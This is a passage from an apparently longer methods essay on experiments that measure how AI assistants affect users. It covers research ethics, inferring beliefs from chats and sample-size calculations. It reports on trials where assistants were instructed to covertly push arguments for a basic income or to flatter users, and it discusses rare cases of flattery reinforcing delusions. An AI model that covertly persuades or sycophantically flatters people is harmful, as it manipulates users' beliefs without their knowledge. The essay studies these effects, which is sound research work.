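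Researchers testing a hidden influence can't tell participants exactly what to look for. Velez and colleagues told participants how long the study would last, what they would be paid and that they might be exposed to persuasive information. A suspicious participant probably couldn't have learned more by asking the assistant, since DeepSeek didn't reveal its instructions when asked in simulated exchanges.

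Akbulut and colleagues concealed less from their participants, who didn't know how much information their assistant had about them. The researchers misled them about one thing, saying that a bonus depended on their performance in a final task, but paid everyone the maximum.

The trials differ more in what participants were told afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues sent every participant, including those who had dropped out, a message that explained the study's purpose and revealed which assistant the person had used. Velez and colleagues describe no such debriefing in their paper. Fully debriefing participants before the planned follow-up survey would have spoiled the test of whether the effects lasted, but that reason to wait no longer applied once they cancelled the survey.

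Debriefing seems most important for people whose views moved most. In this trial, those were the people who had the open conversation, and they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. People who heard only praise of social media had less chance to notice the attempt to persuade them. Eight weeks later, they were still less inclined to say that scientists consider social media harmful, and a short, balanced summary of the evidence could have corrected that.

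People who learn that researchers misled them may want to withdraw their data. Akbulut and colleagues let participants request the removal of their surveys and chats, and one person did. Withdrawals can unbalance a trial if people object more to one assistant than to another, but a single request can't do much harm. In practice, the right to withdraw ends when researchers destroy the link between names and data, because they can no longer find a person's records. Velez and colleagues don't describe a procedure for withdrawing data.

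Researchers who can read chats as they arrive also have to decide what to do if someone mentions suicide. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them at once to unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. They instructed the assistant to praise social media, but to stop arguing and point the person to help at any sign of distress, and never to discourage professional care. Akbulut and colleagues read conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people, noticed that the model sometimes made emotional topics more intense, and changed its instructions before the main trial.

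Both precautions required researchers to read private conversations. Researchers who receive a donated chat history may discover a crisis months too late, and those who receive only labels from a participant's phone may never learn of one. The software could still show the participant a helpline number without notifying anyone else.

### Inferring beliefs from chats

Researchers with thousands of chats could have a model estimate what each person believes instead of running surveys. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as a starting point, but warn that without proper validation they are only weak approximations that hold in a particular context.

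People write many things to an assistant that they don't believe. A user who asks for arguments against a basic income may oppose it, or may be preparing to argue with someone who does. A user may call her brother "manipulative" only because the assistant used the word first. In an experiment, a flattering assistant could change how people write about their relatives without changing what they think of them, and a score based on their messages would then wrongly show an effect on belief.

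Having people check the model's labels isn't enough to establish that the model has identified a user's beliefs correctly. The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues used agreed well with human readers about whether ChatGPT had helped with a submission (a kappa of 0.76), but a reader can judge that from the chat. The chat may not show what Marta believes, so the model and the human readers could agree perfectly about her beliefs and both be wrong.

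Researchers need to compare the text score with participants' own answers. After a random tenth of the chats about a relative, they could ask the participant to rate on a slider how fairly that relative treats her. A useful score would rise and fall with each person's ratings, as well as separating people who get on with their relatives from people who don't. A given score would also correspond to the same average rating for users of the flattering assistant and users of the plain one. If the flattering group scores 8 points higher on the text but gives the same ratings, the score difference reflects vocabulary rather than belief.

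Even an unbiased score makes effects look smaller. If the score correlates at 0.5 with the slider answers, an assistant that changes those answers by 0.10 SD will change the score by only about 0.05 SD, provided the assistant affects the text only through the belief. If Marta stops mentioning her brother, she gets no score. They may have made up, or she may have stopped speaking to him, and the researchers would have to ask her which.

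## How many people, and how many answers, are needed

Suppose a month with a flattering assistant raises people's confidence by 0.10 SD. A trial with 100 people in each group would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in nine. The rest of the time, flattery would appear to have no effect. With about 1,570 people in each group, the trial would detect the effect four times out of five. Researchers have to work out the group size before they recruit anyone, because they can't add people once the study is over.

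### The minimum detectable effect

The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two groups of n people each, and an effect in SD units, it is

standard error = √(2(1 − R²) / n)

where R² is the share of the variation in people's final answers that their baseline answers predict. Without a baseline survey, R² is zero.

In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push half of the estimates below the line. For 80% of them to land above it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

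minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 80% is the trial's power, its probability of finding an effect of that size. Bloom (1995) explains the same calculation for a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. This lowers the significance threshold to 1.65 standard errors and the multiplier to 2.49.

Combining the two formulas gives the number of people per group:

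n = 15.7 × (1 − R²) / effect²

| True effect (SD) | An estimate of this size | People per group, no baseline | People per group, R² = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation | 121 | 30 |
| 0.20 | Lower social satisfaction with a sycophantic assistant | 392 | 98 |
| 0.10 | – | 1,570 | 392 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert arguments | 13,600 | 3,400 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. The covert arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, so a trial needs over a hundred times as many people to detect their effect.

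The trial of covert arguments ended with 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the comparison group. The standard error was 0.018, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.05 SD in a two-sided test and 0.045 SD in the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had registered. If the true effect was 0.034 SD, the one-sided test had about a 60% chance of detecting it.

The result was still statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains how this can happen. In this trial, an estimate only had to exceed about 0.030 to be significant. The minimum detectable effect is higher so that a trial will probably detect a true effect of that size even if chance lowers the estimate. A two-sided test of the same data would have given a p-value of about 0.05, almost exactly at the usual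 threshold for significance.

The researchers included 514 people from the open-conversation group in the comparison group because those people had used the same plain assistant until the final survey. Leaving them out would have made the standard error about 12% larger.

### What baseline answers are worth

Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's view of a basic income and a few other facts, such as trust in the assistant. Without baseline answers, the same 2,566 people would have given a standard error of about 0.040 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.11. Judging by the standard errors, the adjustment improved precision as much as recruiting nearly five times as many people would have.

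Background facts about participants are a poor substitute for their earlier answers when trying to reduce the required sample. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) cites a study in which commercial and administrative data predicted people's choice for president with an R² of only 0.005, so adjusting for such data would reduce the required sample by half a percent.

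A baseline survey reduces the required sample much more if it asks several questions on the same subject instead of one. In a door-to-door canvassing experiment on abortion attitudes, Broockman and colleagues found that answers to a single question before and after correlated at 0.5 on average, while an index of several questions correlated at 0.9. Squaring these correlations gives an R² of 0.25 for the single question and 0.81 for the index. The required sample is therefore 75% of what it would be without a baseline for the single question and 19% for the index, or about a quarter as many people.

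The number of people needed also depends on whether researchers subtract each person's baseline answer from their last one or adjust for the baseline in a regression. If the two answers have equal variance and correlation r, the remaining variance is 2(1 − r) times that variance after subtraction and 1 − r² times that variance after adjustment.

| Correlation between baseline and final answers | Variance left after subtracting | Variance left after adjusting |
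|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Subtracting the first answer from the last doesn't improve precision when the two have a correlation of 0.5, and reduces it when the correlation is lower, because the difference contains the noise in both answers. Adjusting for the first answer never reduces precision in a large trial. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston nonetheless report in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that political scientists have rarely measured outcomes beforehand in survey experiments, for fear that doing so would change the results.

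### When few people meet the behaviour

These figures are for the average effect on everyone in a group. If only a share p of the group is exposed to the behaviour under study, the average effect is p times the effect on those exposed, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/p². In the covert group, assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points, so the factor is 1/0.51² = 3.8. To detect an effect of 0.10 SD on the people exposed, researchers without a baseline survey would need about 6,000 people per group instead of 1,570.

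A study quickly becomes unaffordable as the share of people exposed falls. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who reach one household in five. If a conversation changes support by 5 percentage points, the group's average changes by only 1 point, and the researchers need about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200.

Raising exposure is therefore often cheaper than recruiting more people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of a basic income, and the added news stories and conversation starters helped raise this to 60%. If each exposure worked equally well, that increase improved statistical power as much as roughly tripling the number of people would have. Velez and colleagues estimate that without these features they would have needed another 11 weeks to reach the same level.

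Canvassing researchers can also reduce the required sample by sending canvassers to the control group with an unrelated message, such as one about recycling, and comparing only the people who opened the door. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1/p instead of 1/p², where p is the share of people reached. Researchers who run their own assistant could do something similar by feeding everyone's opening messages to both versions afterwards and comparing only the people to whom the covert version would have mentioned the subject. At 51% exposure, this would nearly halve the required sample. But an assistant doesn't reply the same way every time, so the replay would misclassify some people, and covert remarks might already have changed what people chose to talk about.

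### Measurement error

Noise in people's answers makes effects look smaller. The measured effect, in SD units, is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise. The one-sentence self-esteem question has a reliability of 0.75, so a change of 0.20 SD in people's actual self-esteem appears as 0.20 × √0.75 = 0.17 SD. Detecting this smaller effect raises the number of people needed per group from 392 to about 523.

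Noise does more damage when researchers want to know how much each person has changed. Suppose confidence with money has an SD of 20 points and a reliability of 0.8, and answers three months apart correlate at 0.7. The variance on each occasion is 400, of which 80 is noise. The variance of the changes is 2 × 400 × (1 − 0.7) = 240, and 160 of that is noise, because each change contains the noise from both occasions. The reliability of the changes is then

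(240 − 160) / 240 = 0.33

Two thirds of the variation in how much people seem to have changed does not reflect real differences between them. If Marta's rating rises by 15 points and Daniel's by 5, it would be rash to conclude that she changed more than he did.

Low reliability in change scores is much less of a problem for measuring average change. If an assistant made everyone exactly 5 points more confident, the reliability of the change scores would be zero because the real changes wouldn't differ between people, yet a trial could easily detect the 5 points. Low reliability is a bigger problem when researchers ask who changed. Suppose people's real changes in confidence correlate at 0.3 with how much they used the assistant. If the change scores have a reliability of 0.33, the observed correlation is only about 0.17, and researchers need around 260 people to detect it instead of 85.

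Daily measures have this problem too. Li and colleagues' five daily questions on design students' self-efficacy had a reliability of 0.96 for differences between students and 0.81 for one student's differences from day to day. Averaging over 14 days removes most of the noise from the estimate of a student's general level, but it doesn't reduce the noise in each day's score.

### More prompts or more people

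Researchers who can't afford more participants are tempted to question the ones they have more often. If the aim is to compare groups of people, this soon stops helping. The variance of one person's average over k answers is

variance of average = ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

where the variance of a single answer is 1 and ρ (rho) is the share of it that comes from lasting differences between people. More answers shrink only the other part. With ρ = 0.6, the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.20 SD changes like this:

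| Answers per person | Variance of a person's average | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 392 | 392 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 275 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 243 | 4,870 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 235 | – |

Going from one answer to four saves 117 people per group. Sixteen further answers from everyone save only another 32.

An intraclass correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, which concerns suicidal thoughts, cites values between 0.54 and 0.67. It expects each person to complete about 60 assessments and calculates that 54 people are needed. By its formula, these 3,240 answers carry as much information about the group's average as 80 independent ones. The protocol then mistakenly treats this 80 as a power of 80%. Power also depends on the size of the effect, so 80 independent answers may be plenty to detect a large effect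 but far too few to detect a small one.

Extra answers are much more useful when researchers compare people with themselves, because each person's usual level cancels out. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) describes the same pattern in studies that follow people over years, where a high correlation between a person's answers reduces power to detect a constant difference between groups but increases power to detect a difference in how the groups change.

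Take the comparison between Marta's answers after a chat and her answers at other moments. If N people each give k answers, and a share q of those follow a chat, the standard error of the average within-person effect is roughly

standard error = √((τ² + (1 − ρ) / (k × q × (1 − q))) / N)

where τ (tau) is the SD of the effect across people, since a chat may help one person more than another. Suppose ρ is 0.6, τ is 0.2 and half of the answers follow a chat.

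| People | Answers per person | Minimum detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.07 |

If the 100 people with 20 answers each were instead split into two groups of 50 with different assistants, the smallest detectable difference between the groups would be 0.44 SD. For the within-person effect, quadrupling the answers helps as much as doubling the people. The benefit of more answers is limited, though, because a hundred people can't show precisely how much the effect varies among everyone else. If only one answer in ten follows a chat, the minimum detectable effect for 100 people with 20 answers each rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

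Collecting many answers from each person can reduce the number of people a study needs. *Using Network Science to Examine Temporal Relationships*, a protocol for a study of exercise and depression in new college students, estimates that 107 people with 30 to 35 daily reports each would give 80% power for a within-person effect of 0.20. A comparison between two groups with one answer per person would need 784 people.

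Panel studies measure each person only a few times, so they need many people even for within-person effects. In *Analytical Wald Power for Lagged Coefficients*, Zihao Cao (2026) works through an example with 400 people, four waves and a cross-lagged effect of 0.08 in the random-intercept model, which gives a power of only about 45%. Based on the example's standard error, 80% power would take around 920 people. *Parent–adolescent interaction quality and adolescent affect* planned 120 people with 20 occasions each for an effect of the same nominal size in daily life, though the two effects may be quite different. Twenty prompts in a few weeks can't replace four waves in a year if the change takes months.

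Cao also describes a choice panel researchers often face. With money for 1,200 surveys, they could question 400 people three times or 300 people four times. The larger group provides more independent observations of people, but the smaller one provides 900 wave-to-wave comparisons instead of 800. The better choice depends on the size of the effect and how long deviations last.

### Power by simulation

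The formula for within-person effects ignores carry-over from one answer to the next, skipped prompts, and people who hardly ever chat. Lafit, Adolf and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of the Number of Participants in Intensive Longitudinal Studies*, note that nobody had derived power formulas for multilevel models with such carry-over, and that formulas for simpler models can be inaccurate in small samples. They recommend simulation and provide a free program for it. For the study of chats and confidence, it would go like this:

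1. The researchers choose plausible values for everything in the model, for instance an effect of 0.10 SD after a chat, a carry-over of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.6.
2. A computer invents answers for 80 people with 56 prompts each and deletes a fifth of them, as if people had skipped those prompts.
3. It fits the planned model to the invented answers and records whether the effect is significant.
4. It repeats this with 1,000 new sets of answers. If the effect is significant in 640 of them, the power is 64%.
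5. The researchers try 100 people, then 120, until the power reaches 80%.

With 1,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. For the random-intercept panel model, Cao has derived a formula that takes far less computing than simulation and gives power estimates that differ from simulated ones by less than one percentage point on average across 30 designs.

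The weak point of the simulation is the choice of values. Li and colleagues planned for a within-person effect of 0.10, which required at least 131 students and 1,834 reports, based on a figure from an earlier study. They found effects of 0.043 and 0.059, and even with 260 students in the analysis, the range for the smaller one only just excluded zero. With 131 students, the range would have been about 40% wider and would have included zero. Researchers can guard against this by running the simulation with an effect half as large as the one they expect.

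### Several outcomes and subgroups

Studies of self-image often measure many outcomes. If an assistant has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each must reach p < 0.005, and the number of people needed per group to detect an effect of 0.20 SD rises from 392 to about 666.

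Holm's method is a little less strict. It applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Velez and colleagues used it for nine ratings of their assistant. People in the covert group were more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, with a p-value of about 0.005 before correction and 0.049 after. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient still, because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results instead of the chance of any false finding.

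Akbulut and colleagues included that method in their plan. They ran 5,000 simulations and aimed for 380 people in each of three groups, enough for at least 90% power to detect an effect of 0.30 SD after the correction. They needed more than the 174 per group that would have given 80% power for a single outcome because they measured many outcomes and wanted higher power.

Comparing subgroups requires a larger sample. An effect estimated in half of the sample has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as one estimated in the full sample, and the difference between two halves has a standard error twice as large. Detecting a difference between halves as big as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself. The covert arguments seemed to move people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 SD and the rest by 0.021 SD, but the p-value for this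 difference was 0.38. Judging by that p-value, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.12 SD or more, which is over three times the overall effect, so it provides very little evidence about whether trust matters.

### Exaggerated estimates

A small study can miss a real effect, and if it does detect one, it tends to overstate the size. Suppose flattery raises self-esteem by 0.05 SD, and researchers without a baseline survey compare two groups of 200. The standard error is 0.10 SD, so only estimates above 0.196 or below −0.196 are significant. If estimates are normally distributed, about 8% of such studies would find a significant effect. Those significant estimates would average 0.24 SD, ignoring sign, which is nearly five times the true effect, and about one in eleven would wrongly indicate that flattery lowers self-esteem.

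If journals and newspapers mostly report significant results, readers mainly see the exaggerated ones. The next team may then plan for an effect of 0.24 SD, recruit 273 people per group, and have about a 9% chance of finding the real effect. Lafit and colleagues give this as another reason to want high power, besides avoiding missed effects.

This problem is much smaller in the trial of covert arguments. If the true effect were 0.034 and the trial were repeated many times, the statistically significant estimates would average about 0.046, which is about a third too high. The risk is greater in studies with a few dozen people per group and ten outcomes, like some of the diary and companion studies. Researchers planning a trial should design it to detect the smallest effect that would matter, because published effects are often too large.

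### When no effect was found

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect large enough to matter or that the study was too small to detect one, and the confidence interval shows which. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's ratings of themselves against the average person rose by a non-significant 0.06 SD, with a standard error of about 0.054, judging by the p-value. If the true effect had been 0.10 SD, a trial with that standard error would have failed to detect it more than half the time.

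An equivalence test checks whether researchers can rule out an effect large enough to matter. They decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.10 SD in either direction, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.15 for ratings against the average person, and from about 0.01 to 0.21 for ratings against people one knows. Both intervals extend above 0.10, so a small effect remains possible.

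Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial gave a clearer result for emotional health, with an estimate of 0.00 and a 90% interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.04. That interval would fall within even a limit of ±0.05.

The choice of limit can decide the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues set theirs at 0.30 SD, the smallest effect they considered of interest. In their trial, people whose assistant remembered earlier chats ended with self-efficacy 0.09 SD lower than the control group (90% interval about −0.21 to 0.03), which rules out an effect of 0.30. But 0.30 is a high limit for five days of conversation, given that three weeks of sycophancy changed social satisfaction by only 0.20. These figures also look larger than they would elsewhere, because the researchers divided by the spread left over after accounting for starting scores.

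Showing that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit takes about as many people as detecting an effect of that size. If the limit is 0.10 SD and the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about 1,710 people per group without a baseline measure, or 430 with a baseline that explains 75% of the variance in the outcome. Ruling out effects of 0.03 SD, close to the covert effect, would take about 4,800 people per group even with that baseline.

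Changes in the percentage of people who support a policy are even harder to detect, because counting each person as simply for or against discards all movement within each camp. When Velez and colleagues counted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 this way, the covert arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the experiment can't rule out a shift of 3 points. The minimum detectable shift was 3.8 points. Reliably detecting a shift of 1 point with this measure would take about 37,000 people.

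### Rare changes and opposite ones

An average effect doesn't show how many people changed. Social satisfaction was 0.19 points lower with the sycophantic assistant, which could mean that everyone dropped by 0.19 points, or that one person in ten dropped by nearly two points and the rest didn't change. Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophancy can affect "even the median user", and point out that the effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or high trust in AI. But tests of whether an effect differs between groups of users are weak, and the averages could differ even if the median user didn't change at all.

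Changes in opposite directions can cancel out completely in the average. Suppose an assistant raises self-esteem by 0.3 SD in half of its users and lowers it by 0.3 SD in the other half. The average doesn't change, but the standard deviation of the answers grows by 4%. Without a baseline, researchers need about 4,200 people per group to detect that. If people's starting answers predict their later ones with an R² of 0.75, researchers can adjust for them and compare the standard deviation that remains. It grows by 17%, so about 330 people per group are enough. Few trials of assistants report this comparison, although it needs no extra data.

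Rare, severe changes are the hardest to detect. If one user in a thousand comes to believe, with an assistant's encouragement, that her family is plotting against her, and her score on a suspicion scale rises by 3 SD, the group's average rises by 0.003 SD. Detecting that would take about 1.7 million people per group. Counting cases takes fewer people than comparing averages, but still too many. Researchers need about 23,500 people per group to tell a rate of two in a thousand from one in a thousand.

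Finding no severe reactions in a study is weak evidence that they don't happen. If none of n people has one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Each group in the sycophancy trial had roughly 340 people, so even if nobody in a group that size had a severe reaction, the rate could still be 0.9%, or 9,000 people among a million users.

Researchers could study severe false beliefs the way epidemiologists usually study rare diseases, by starting with the people affected. They would match people who have developed such a belief with similar users who haven't, and compare their chat records from the months before the belief developed. If the assistant had heavily flattered 45% of the affected people and 30% of the others, about 160 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, which corresponds to nearly double the risk. But this design doesn't randomly assign people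 to assistants, and someone who already suspects her family may seek out an assistant that agrees with her.
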